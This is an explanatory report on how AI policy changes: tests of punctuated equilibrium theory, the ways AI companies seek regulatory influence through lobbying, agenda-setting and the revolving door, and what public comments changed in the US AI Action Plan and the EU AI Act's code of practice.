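The 2003 study covered only the United States, whose constitution was designed to make change hard. Baumgartner and colleagues extended the test to Denmark and Belgium, where parliamentary governments can usually pass their own bills. They collected 32 data series across the three countries and compared early and late stages of policymaking within each country. They reasoned that institutions in the same country face the same social problems, so differences between stages must come from the institutions.

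All 32 series departed from the normal distribution. The table gives simple averages of the values that Baumgartner and colleagues list, with ordinary kurtosis before L-kurtosis. The averages use an L-kurtosis of 0.25 for Danish radio news, on the assumption that the listed value of 0.025 is a misprint.

| Country | Inputs, such as elections and news | Policy processes, such as bills and laws | Budgets |
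|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.1 / 0.26 | 28.7 / 0.26 | 61.3 / 0.51 |
| Denmark | 12.0 / 0.25 | 23.6 / 0.29 | 142.6 / 0.46 |
| Belgium | 15.6 / 0.24 | 15.8 / 0.30 | 57.8 / 0.64 |

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that change becomes steadily more extreme from inputs to processes to budgets. The increase from processes to budgets is clear in every country by both kurtosis and L-kurtosis, but the increase from inputs to processes is doubtful. By L-kurtosis, which they consider more accurate, changes in American policy processes are no more extreme than changes in American inputs. By ordinary kurtosis, the two stages barely differ in Belgium.

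This matters for AI because most of the rules in dispute are laws, orders and codes, and very few are budgets. The lawmaking data also count the laws Congress passed on each subject, so a minor amendment is weighted the same as a landmark act. The data therefore measure jumps in attention better than jumps in what the law requires.

The budget findings have held up across a wider range of governments. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) studied national budgets in the United States, Canada and five European countries, along with spending by American states and Danish local governments. Budget changes followed a power law in all of them. The parameters of the power law varied by country in line with formal institutions, which suggests that constitutions affect how large the jumps are but don't prevent them. A later paper, *Explaining Punctuations*,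 extended the American series to 2009 and found the same high peak and wide tails.

### Other causes of heavy tails

Heavy tails are a sign of friction only if the signals themselves follow a bell curve. In *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019), the political scientist Bruce Desmarais showed that the variance of the signals must also stay constant over time, and he gave an example, a question from a major opinion survey, where it did not. Suppose that signals follow a bell curve every year, with a standard deviation of 1 in calm years and 3 in turbulent ones, and that half the years are turbulent. Pooling the years gives a kurtosis of about 4.9, compared with 3 for a bell curve. A government that responded in exact proportion to these signals would therefore produce heavy tails without any friction.

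The objection is weaker against the budget results. If calm and turbulent years are equally common, pooling them can't push kurtosis above 6, however large the changes in turbulent years. Rarer upheavals could push it higher, but an average above 70 would require very rare and very large ones. Baumgartner and colleagues can also point to their comparisons within countries, since turbulent times affect hearings and budgets alike. But that reply depends on the differences between stages, which are small outside budgets.

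Imitation is another possible cause. Officials, lobbyists and journalists copy one another, and a small change can set off a chain of others, as in a financial bubble. Jones and colleagues conceded in 2003 that they could not separate these cascades from friction, because both produce heavy tails. News coverage is hard to explain by friction alone, because editors can switch subjects easily and their coverage still came in bursts in all three countries. Someone who sees a surge of AI bills after a scandal therefore can't tell from its size whether legislators were clearing a backlog or copying each other.

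Kaplaner and Steinebach question the measurements. They simulated researchers who draw samples from a normal distribution and call policy punctuated whenever the sample's L-kurtosis is more than 0.05 above the normal value. With samples of about 50, the simulated researchers wrongly found punctuation nearly 15 percent of the time. Kaplaner and Steinebach prefer the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It runs from 0, when every period has the same amount of change, to 1, when a single period contains all the change. In the invented case, it rises from 0.375 for the signals to 0.77 for the legislature's actions, because all the action falls in two of the eight sessions.

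Small samples are a problem for some of the Belgian series, which rest on ten years of changes, but they are unlikely to explain budget values of 0.46 to 0.64, several times the figure for a normal distribution. Derek Epp and Baumgartner, in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014), called the findings on heavy tails "highly robust". This answers doubts about whether the tails exist, but leaves open what causes them.

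### The borrowed biology and the missing dates

The name "punctuated equilibrium" comes from evolutionary biology. In 1972 the paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that most species appear suddenly in the fossil record and then change little until they die out. Eldredge welcomed the idea's spread to other fields, but Gould warned against applying it to subjects where it would be harder to measure. The political scientist David Prindle made a similar complaint, according to the Oregon State University notes. He argued that Baumgartner and Jones turned a scientific concept into a metaphor, because biologists can point to measurable trends in fossils while political scientists have no agreed unit for a small policy change. Cairney (2013) points out that policy scholars more generally use "evolution" sometimes as a metaphor and sometimes as a literal description.

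The criticism is fair about the early case studies, where a researcher had to judge what counted as a jump. Later work relies much less on that judgment. Jones and colleagues derive their predictions from the costs of making decisions, and they define a punctuated pattern by how far it departs from a normal distribution. The theory does not depend on its biological name. The statistics still can't show whether any one law was a punctuation.

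Some researchers have looked for punctuations in particular cases and found none. Givel (2010), in *The Evolution of the Theoretical Foundations of Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, lists forest policy in the Pacific Northwest, federal rules on car fuel efficiency, and state tobacco policy, which he studied himself. Campaigners pressed all 50 states for higher tobacco taxes and stricter rules between 1990 and 2003, but most of the resulting policies favored the industry. By Givel's account, even the national cigarette settlement of 1998, which Baumgartner and Jones offer as a success for challengers who found a new venue, had no significant effect on sales or profits. He attributes this to the power of the tobacco lobby. Baumgartner and Jones had already accepted that many mobilizations fail, so these cases don't refute them. But the cases show that a burst of activity can leave an industry's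 position mostly intact, which is a reason to look at what a new AI law changes as well as how much attention it received.

The theory is still weakest at predicting timing. Jones and colleagues compare policy to earthquakes, because geologists know how often quakes of each size occur but can't say when the next one will come. Jones and colleagues also admit that their method is worse than ordinary regression at ruling out rival explanations. *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project* (Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin, 2015) reviews the theory and measurements behind the large databases that grew out of this research, and criticizes the databases as measurement systems. Jones published a reply, which the Comparative Agendas Project hosts. In *From There to Here* (2012), he and Baumgartner had already argued that how much further research a theory prompts matters more than whether it is right or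 wrong.

By that standard they have done well, since other researchers have applied their methods in dozens of countries. But their work is little help to a lobbyist or campaigner who needs to know whether Congress will act on AI this year. Even estimating the odds of a large jump takes a long record. Jones and colleagues had to pool many subjects because no single policy had enough years of data, and the record for frontier AI rules covers only about four years.

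## How AI companies gain and keep influence

Culpepper found that businesses tend to get the policies they want when few voters are watching, because they know the subject and can afford to lobby for years. AI companies can use the same advantages to help officials write better rules, or to get rules that serve the companies at the public's expense, which scholars call regulatory capture.

### Telling capture from useful expertise

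The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, quotes his claim that an industry normally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In this theory, established companies often want strict rules. If a government requires a license, the companies that already hold one face fewer competitors and can charge more. Later scholars widened the idea. A 2006 review by Ernesto Dal Bó gives a definition that covers any way special interests affect what the state does, which would include a company persuading a senator to fix a drafting error.

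Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), use a stricter test. Capture requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence on policymakers caused. The outcome can be a rule that is too strict, too weak or badly enforced, or no rule at all. It isn't capture if officials write a bad rule without any help from industry, or if companies persuade them to adopt a good one.

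California's SB 53 shows how hard this test is to apply. There is good evidence that industry opposition narrowed the bill. But whether that harmed the public depends on whether the independent audits its sponsor dropped would have made people safer at a reasonable cost, and nobody can know that because the audits never took place. People also disagree about what regulation is for. In 17 interviews with Wei and colleagues, experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

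Those interviews took place in January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and people from think tanks, and none of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, information management in nine, and status and the media in seven each. The list may have prompted some answers, and the counts don't measure how much each channel changed policy. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US AI policy, but many worried about how much influence it had. The interviews came before the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53, so the study is best read as a record of early views.

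### Setting the agenda and managing information

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and remedies officials consider. Companies do this partly through broad arguments about the stakes. Interviewees often heard them claim that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or that a country has to choose between safety and innovation. An official who accepts either claim has a reason to reject a bill to regulate AI without considering its details.

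Companies can also draw attention to some harms and away from others. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the focus on generated text and images left out police, military and surveillance uses. When critics raised those uses, developers replied that somebody else was responsible for them.

AI companies also gain influence by offering officials ready-made safety policies. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments that grow stricter as its models become more capable, and the White House announced voluntary commitments from several AI companies. A think-tank executive thought that such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation. This may be one reason the state AI bills that became law mostly mirrored what companies already did. Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation can do good, and it gives officials something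 workable to copy. But officials who start from a company's policy are less likely to ask for something that no company does.

Companies also prefer to argue about technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more about its own statistics and can always produce more of them. Officials need to understand the details, but groups without engineers struggle to take part once everyone treats a political choice as a technical one. Heclo feared something similar when he wrote about issue networks.

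Developers also have an advantage because they decide what outsiders learn about their models. Interviewees pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies would not reveal what data they trained on. Companies also choose which success stories to publish, and these can make new rules look unnecessary. Secrecy affects policy even when the motive is commercial. For example, companies withhold training figures for commercial reasons, so legislators set computing thresholds without them. Only one interviewee mentioned the opposite tactic of sending an agency more written comments than its staff can assess.

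### What the lobbying records show

Lobbying is the best-documented way AI companies seek influence, because US law requires regular reports of spending and subjects. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023, and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that it spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $2.11 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which compared the companies' filings. Meta spent the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

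| Company | July to September 2026 | Earlier spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | $5.1 million in the same quarter of 2023 | Gold, Axios |
| Apple | $3.1 million | $1.8 million in the same quarter of 2023 | UA.News, Axios |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | $640,000 in all of 2024 | Infobae |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | At least $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023 | Infobae, Axios |
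| OpenAI | $1.53 million | No more than $1 million in any quarter before 2026 | Infobae, UA.News |

These totals cover every subject, not just AI. Apple also lobbied on tariffs, and Nvidia on 6G networks. Nvidia calculates its spending under tax law and the other two AI companies under the lobbying law, so their figures are not exactly comparable. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts the three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. Their own filings add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in contributions from AI companies and wealthy individuals to election groups before the 2026 midterms, far more than either total.

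Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. One in four lobbyists now works on AI, Sludge (2026) reported, based on Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). That report counted anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles, so the figure doesn't measure how much time lobbyists spent on these subjects.

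The filings list the bills and offices involved but not what a company asked for. Some companies favor more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Nvidia and Anthropic spent almost the same amount in the third quarter of 2026 but disagree about selling advanced chips to China, so we can learn little from their combined spending about which way the industry is pushing. Steinhauser's description fits the trade associations better. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these groups generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

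AI companies have been making the case for government support as much as trying to deter regulation, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Federal policy has moved in the direction that big spenders on lobbying wanted. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* mentions government support for data centers and the White House's reversal of a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. But an administration that already favored these policies would have adopted them without any lobbying.

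Much of the contact never appears in these records. Interviewees described private dinners and panels, and one said that officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing seems rude. Lobbyists often present such meetings as lessons about a fast-moving technology. According to Sludge, academics told the Associated Press that this gives lobbyists an advantage over impartial public-policy groups. The imbalance is similar in Europe, where 77 percent of the AI meetings that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry.

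### Academics, status and the press

Companies can also reach officials indirectly, through people whom officials trust. Universities rarely have the computing power to study large models, so many researchers depend on companies for it, and companies tend to support work that is useful to them. A company can find academics who already agree with it and offer them advisory posts, professorships or research partnerships. Those academics' views then become more prominent, though they hold them sincerely.

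In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) point out that large technology companies sponsor the main academic conferences on the social effects of AI. These include FAccT, where they presented this paper, and AIES, where Wei and colleagues presented theirs. So sponsorship doesn't stop researchers from criticizing the sponsors. It could still affect what they choose to study, but that is much harder to detect.

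Status also gives executives influence. An employee of a European think tank said that politicians like to be close to a "cool tech CEO", which makes them more receptive to the executive's views. Executives who oppose regulation also dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that only people who build AI understand its risks. Industry experts often do know more than their critics, which makes their influence harder to counter. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency company sent former senior officials, who mixed helpful information with points that suited the company.

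Press coverage can add to companies' status. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles about AI in which no civil society voice was among the 25 most-quoted people and organizations. In a separate study of the *New York Times*, representatives of technology companies supplied 67 percent of quotations and civil society 6 percent. Reporters quote the companies whose products they are covering, so the imbalance doesn't prove that companies controlled the coverage. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought some outlets were strongly hostile to the industry. Both press studies predate September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation made insiders' warnings national news.

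### Hiring between government and industry

The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between government and the industries it regulates. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, took a stake in the French AI company Mistral and advised it. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. In Washington, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI, which shows it had access, though a company of its size might have gotten both seats without the hire.

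Hiring may also give companies influence before anyone changes jobs, because a staffer who hopes to work in the industry has a reason not to make enemies there. One think-tank expert predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be in great demand for their contacts. Companies also pay for some technical posts in government. The former congressional staffer said that technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. Steering an office away from unworkable proposals is part of an expert's job, but if the proposals were sound, the companies' funding helped them get a weaker law.

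Interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door between AI companies and government mattered in early 2024. Strict limits on it would make it harder for governments to hire the people they need who understand the technology, because most of them work in industry.

### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane and colleagues studied how often the mechanisms AI companies use to gain influence appear in the news. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and drew on research into industries such as tobacco and oil to list 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and exaggerating what AI can do. Members of the team then identified 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

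The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 about capture that they had collected. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation from the periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the collected articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones, so the measured frequency of a mechanism depends heavily on how the articles were chosen. It also depends on what reporters can see, and private meetings rarely make the news even if they are common.

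Two people labeled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed in part on 44, and had nothing in common on 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to handle difficult material, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team might have counted differently. The categories are also broad. Only 11 of the 75 Reuters stories contained no mechanism, partly because the list includes breaking existing laws and complaining publicly about unfair rules. A mechanism counts whether or not a bad policy followed, so the 249 instances are not 249 cases of capture under the two-part test. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

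The findings about arguments are more useful. Forty-nine of the articles contained an argument that could justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape. Eight articles both showed officials adopting the industry's account of the issue and contained an appeal to competitiveness. This supports the interviewees' emphasis on agenda-setting, although officials who want economic growth can reach the competitiveness argument on their own.

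### ChatGPT and "super policy entrepreneurs"

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, argue that the launch of ChatGPT strengthened the largest technology companies. They treat the launch as a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. They use the political scientist John Kingdon's multiple streams framework, in which policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together. Different people usually dominate each of these three streams. Academics and journalists define problems, consultants and administrators develop proposals, and politicians judge the public mood. The paper argues that large technology companies now act in all three streams.

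*The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) builds on Kingdon's idea of a policy entrepreneur, someone who promotes a proposal and waits for the right moment to attach it to a problem. It calls large technology companies "super" policy entrepreneurs because they do this in all three of Kingdon's streams (problems, policies and politics), at every stage of policymaking and in many policy subsystems at once. An oil company mostly keeps to policies that affect oil, while Microsoft or Alphabet works across many sectors and countries. Governments also rely on these companies' products, and they can't easily threaten a supplier they have no way to replace. *Infrastructural Capture*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, describes an American state that increasingly performs essential functions on a few companies' cloud systems and platforms.

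This is a theory, not a measurement of how companies' influence changed after November 2022. Khanal and his co-authors call the super policy entrepreneur an ideal type, meaning a deliberately simplified model, so a company's defeats don't refute it. Being active in every stream doesn't guarantee a company success in any of them. In June 2026 the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, PYMNTS reported, and the Federal Trade Commission later sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Khanal and his co-authors accept that institutions and politics limit what companies can do. Taeihagh told NUS, his university in Singapore, that public backlash can still block companies.

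ChatGPT also drew groups outside the technology industry into lobbying on AI. Axios reported that by late 2023 the record industry, the major sports leagues, Coca-Cola and AARP, which represents older Americans, had mentioned AI in lobbying disclosures. Schattschneider would have called this a widening conflict. ChatGPT's release could have made the largest companies more powerful while also giving them more opponents.

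### Strict rules or weak ones

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that AI companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to limit competition. One of them, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars, because the cost already kept most competitors out. Public debate about AI, however, often assumes Stigler's version of capture, in which leading companies welcome strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. OpenAI's call for licenses in 2023 seemed to fit that account, but the company had also lobbied in Brussels against treating its GPT models as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

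The changes to SB 53 give this worry some support. The bill's revenue threshold rose fivefold while trade groups were opposing the bill, whereas a company that hoped to burden its smaller rivals would want the law to cover them.

Anthropic is harder to classify because the lower computing threshold it now proposes could burden its rivals but also cover many of its own models. This is still consistent with Stigler's theory, since a rule that raises a company's costs can help that company if it hurts rivals more. The former congressional staffer described a cheaper strategy, in which large companies ask lawmakers to require what they already do, and competitors have to pay to catch up.

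Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it. Baptists supported bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they made money selling alcohol illegally. Likewise, a developer can sincerely believe that a safety rule is necessary and also profit from it. The test for regulatory capture is whether the rule is good for the public, and the developer's profit doesn't settle that question.

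### "Capture" as an accusation

Companies and investors can also use the charge of capture to defeat regulation. Opponents of a bill can claim that big companies wrote it to shut out rivals. People who distrust big companies may then turn against the bill, even if most of those companies oppose it too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture made by businesses with something to gain. One of their examples is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which first registered to lobby in 2023 and whose founder Marc Andreessen has been outspoken against AI regulation. Wei and colleagues also cite research on Boston's ride-for-hire industry, where claims of capture helped make deregulation look legitimate.

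*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator for AI, partly because AI companies could come to dominate it even without corruption. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies whose interests are threatened by AI could also press the regulator for protection. Stigler's theory of regulatory capture gives no reason to expect that only AI companies would try to influence the regulator.

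But doing without a regulator doesn't remove industry influence. The interviewees feared an absence of rules, among other outcomes, and private bodies are vulnerable to industry influence too. Wei and colleagues report concerns that AI auditors may not be independent enough of the companies whose systems they assess, and that companies can put more money and staff than others into the committees that write technical standards.

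Anyone who alleges regulatory capture should be able to name the policy, explain how it harms the public and identify the channel that companies used. Before a bill passes, the charge can only be a prediction. It is hardest to judge when Congress has passed nothing, because industry pressure can stop a bill, but so can the ordinary difficulty of getting one through both houses. A company that opposed the bill will look influential in either case.

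## What formal consultations change in the United States and the European Union

A formal consultation leaves a better record than private lobbying. A government publishes a draft or a list of questions, collects written replies and later publishes its decision, so anyone can compare what each group wanted with what it got. By that comparison, companies have fared well in both the United States and the European Union, but it is much harder to show that their submissions were the reason.

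### From proposed rule to final rule

US federal agencies write most of their binding rules through notice and comment, a procedure Congress created in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule and invites anyone to comment. It must consider the comments and answer the significant ones when it publishes the final rule, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). People affected by the rule can challenge it in court, and judges can strike it down if the agency disregarded the comments.

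Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report every large training run within 30 days of starting it. A company replies that it can't know a run's final size so early, and a university group replies that the size threshold misses some dangerous models. The agency may change the deadline and keep the threshold, but it has to explain both choices. If it leaves an objection unanswered, a court could strike down the whole rule.

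Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025) found that 182 of the roughly 600 final rules six science agencies issued in the first six months of President Trump's second term had bypassed public comment. Some of those exemptions were probably legitimate, so 182 is not a count of violations.

A request for information comes before a proposed rule and commits the agency to much less. Regulation Writers' *Regulatory Glossary* explains that agencies usually issue such early notices before doing much research of their own. The agency has not drafted a rule, so nobody can object to a particular clause. It doesn't have to answer the replies, and it may never propose a rule. But officials have ruled out fewer options at this stage, so a good argument could have more effect. The federal government's best-known consultation on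 AI, for the 2025 AI Action Plan, was a request for information.

### Who supplies the evidence

Scholars have worried that companies could swamp regulators with technical material, a problem known as information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea using 40 federal dockets on AI. A docket is the file an agency keeps on one proceeding, and all 40 had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and removed those shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates and some other files. They then used language models to extract and help classify the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

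Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers adjusted for length when comparing groups. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At that length, universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.15 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. By the study's estimates, a university comment contained about as many citations as a business comment twice its length. Universities also cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

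Businesses weren't unusual in citing their own work. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and 13 of those 38 were civil society organizations. Around 42 percent of the research articles that commenters cited were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and no type of commenter cited preprints reliably more than another.

This is good evidence that companies don't overwhelm agencies with references in public comments. It is weaker evidence about information in general, because a developer may describe its own test results without citing anything, and the agency may have no other source for them.

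Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any of this evidence changed a decision. Many of the dockets never produced a regulation, which left no outcome to test. An agency can accept the facts in a well-sourced comment and still reject its advice when the dispute is about how much risk or cost to accept.

### Do comments change rules?

Most research on what consultations change covers subjects other than frontier AI, where there are many finished rules to compare. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules, while other commenters did not, and that business influence grew with businesses' share of commenters. Earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage.

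Alexander Love's more recent study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 distinguished between agencies citing a comment and changing the rule. Its main result, according to Tran and colleagues, was that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that a visible reply helps an agency defend its rule in court while keeping the policy it wanted. A company cited throughout a final rule may therefore have had very little effect on its binding text.

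*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) linked 42.3 million comments to 22,400 final rules and used language models to judge the matches. Agencies took wording directly from 26 percent of the comments about provisions they had added after the proposal, and from 10.8 percent of those about provisions they had modified. These percentages overstate a typical commenter's chances because they leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same, so they don't necessarily contradict Love. In their replies, agencies fully agreed with comments in 25 percent of cases and partially agreed in 11 percent, which is close to the one-third of citations that came with a change in Love's data.

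Shared wording between a comment and a final rule does not prove that the comment caused the change. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) looked for effects of comments on Environmental Protection Agency rules, which they broke down into 12,243 separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. The agency revised 69 percent of the obligations that drew five or more commenters and 51.5 percent of the rest. Within any one rulemaking, however, the difference was too uncertain to count as an effect. Most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on.

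Fan and Yao conclude that inequality mostly arises before the agency responds, because only some groups can find and understand the obligations that matter to them. The unreported licensing notice for the Pilgrim nuclear plant is an earlier example. A small AI company or a parents' group may have a good objection to a technical definition but never learn that an agency has proposed it.

Campaigns that send an agency thousands of similar letters are most likely to work indirectly, by drawing in members of Congress, according to *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, part of a study of public pressure on agencies. The letters may matter less to the agency as evidence than as a sign of who else might join the dispute.

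### Ten thousand replies to the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to write an action plan to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. The White House accepted public comments from February 6 to March 15. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort the 10,068 published comments. Sixteen came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everyone else, including individuals, universities, trade groups and companies outside technology. The researchers discarded the remaining 485 as off-topic, unserious or too vague.

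The White House published the plan on July 23. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, compared it with 755 comments from organizations. The table lists several requests, as described by IAPP, Carvão and colleagues and Tech Brew (2025), alongside what the plan contained.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| More energy and infrastructure for data centers | Many organizations | Investment in the grid and faster permits, partly through weaker environmental rules |
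| Federal law overriding state AI laws | OpenAI, Google and others | A direction to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds |
| Government testing of powerful models | Anthropic | Support for AI evaluations and a continuing role for NIST |
| Easier access to copyrighted training data | OpenAI and Google | Nothing |
| Stronger copyright enforcement | Media and entertainment groups, and nearly all individuals | Nothing |
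| A national privacy law | Many organizations | Nothing |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses of AI | Many organizations | No general requirements |

Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* concluded that the administration seemed ready to give the major AI companies nearly everything they had asked for except copyright exemptions. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduced a statement in which Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. Anthropic and the White House both had reason to publicize the match, which suggested that the company had influence and the administration had support.

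The comments probably weren't the main cause of the match, because the January order had already promised to remove barriers to AI development. The plan also prioritized opposing "woke AI", which only a few organizations had emphasized. Companies disagreed about chip export controls, according to The Conference Board, a business research group, so the plan could not have satisfied all of them on that subject.

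Copyright is the clearest case where a large number of comments did not lead to a policy. More than 9,000 individuals commented, and nearly all of them raised it. At least some of the letters about AI and copyright were near-duplicates, which suggests an organized campaign. The plan left the subject out, though Trump argued in his speech announcing the plan that enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation. OpenAI and Google did not get a written exemption either, although leaving the law unchanged suited developers better than it suited artists who wanted stronger enforcement.

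### Consultations without an answer

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. In 2024, the United States requested comment on models whose weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) anyone can download. It received 326 replies, about 74 percent of them from individuals. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI and published 447, of which 36 percent came from individuals. Colombia received 73 submissions on its plan for ethical AI, most of them from academics.

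None of the three governments advertised its consultation widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found that none set up a process for telling people what it had done with their comments. They conclude that policymakers weren't really listening, but the evidence for this is weaker, since officials can use a comment without saying so. Even so, people who never hear what happened to their comments have little reason to send more.

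Drafters can report how they used the feedback they received, as an expert group advising California did in 2025. The group published a draft report on frontier AI in March and received more than 60 submissions, with academia, business and civil society each supplying at least a quarter. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), summarizes the feedback and explains how the group incorporated it. It doesn't attribute comments to individual contributors, so readers can see what the consultation changed but not who persuaded the drafters.

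### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The EU chose a more elaborate process and let outsiders help write the detailed commitments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, but the rules on general-purpose models came late in the negotiations, after the release of ChatGPT. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers, while France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. Negotiators settled the matter that December in a 36-hour session.

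The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice.

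Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) blamed lobbying for the weakening of these rules. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, used internal documents to argue that large technology companies had privileged access to senior policymakers in the last stages, and that major member states supported the companies' aims. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes the code to more practical constraints, arguing that general-purpose AI was added to the law late, which left its provisions vague, and that formal standard-setting would have taken too long. Both accounts can be true, since lobbying may have weakened the binding text while the short timetable meant a code had to fill in the details.

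### Who could attend which meetings

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the code. Euronews (2025) reported that some 1,000 participants could give feedback in plenary sessions and workshops. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs leading the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, says that fifteen American companies were invited, nearly half of the reported list. The paper draws on interviews and leaked lobbying papers.

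About 350 other organizations had no access to those workshops and, according to people the investigators interviewed, never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, participants could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, and officials normally considered the ten with the most votes. The AI Office, the Commission unit in charge of the code, held a dedicated workshop for civil society only after the third draft, and told participants then that only minor changes were still possible.

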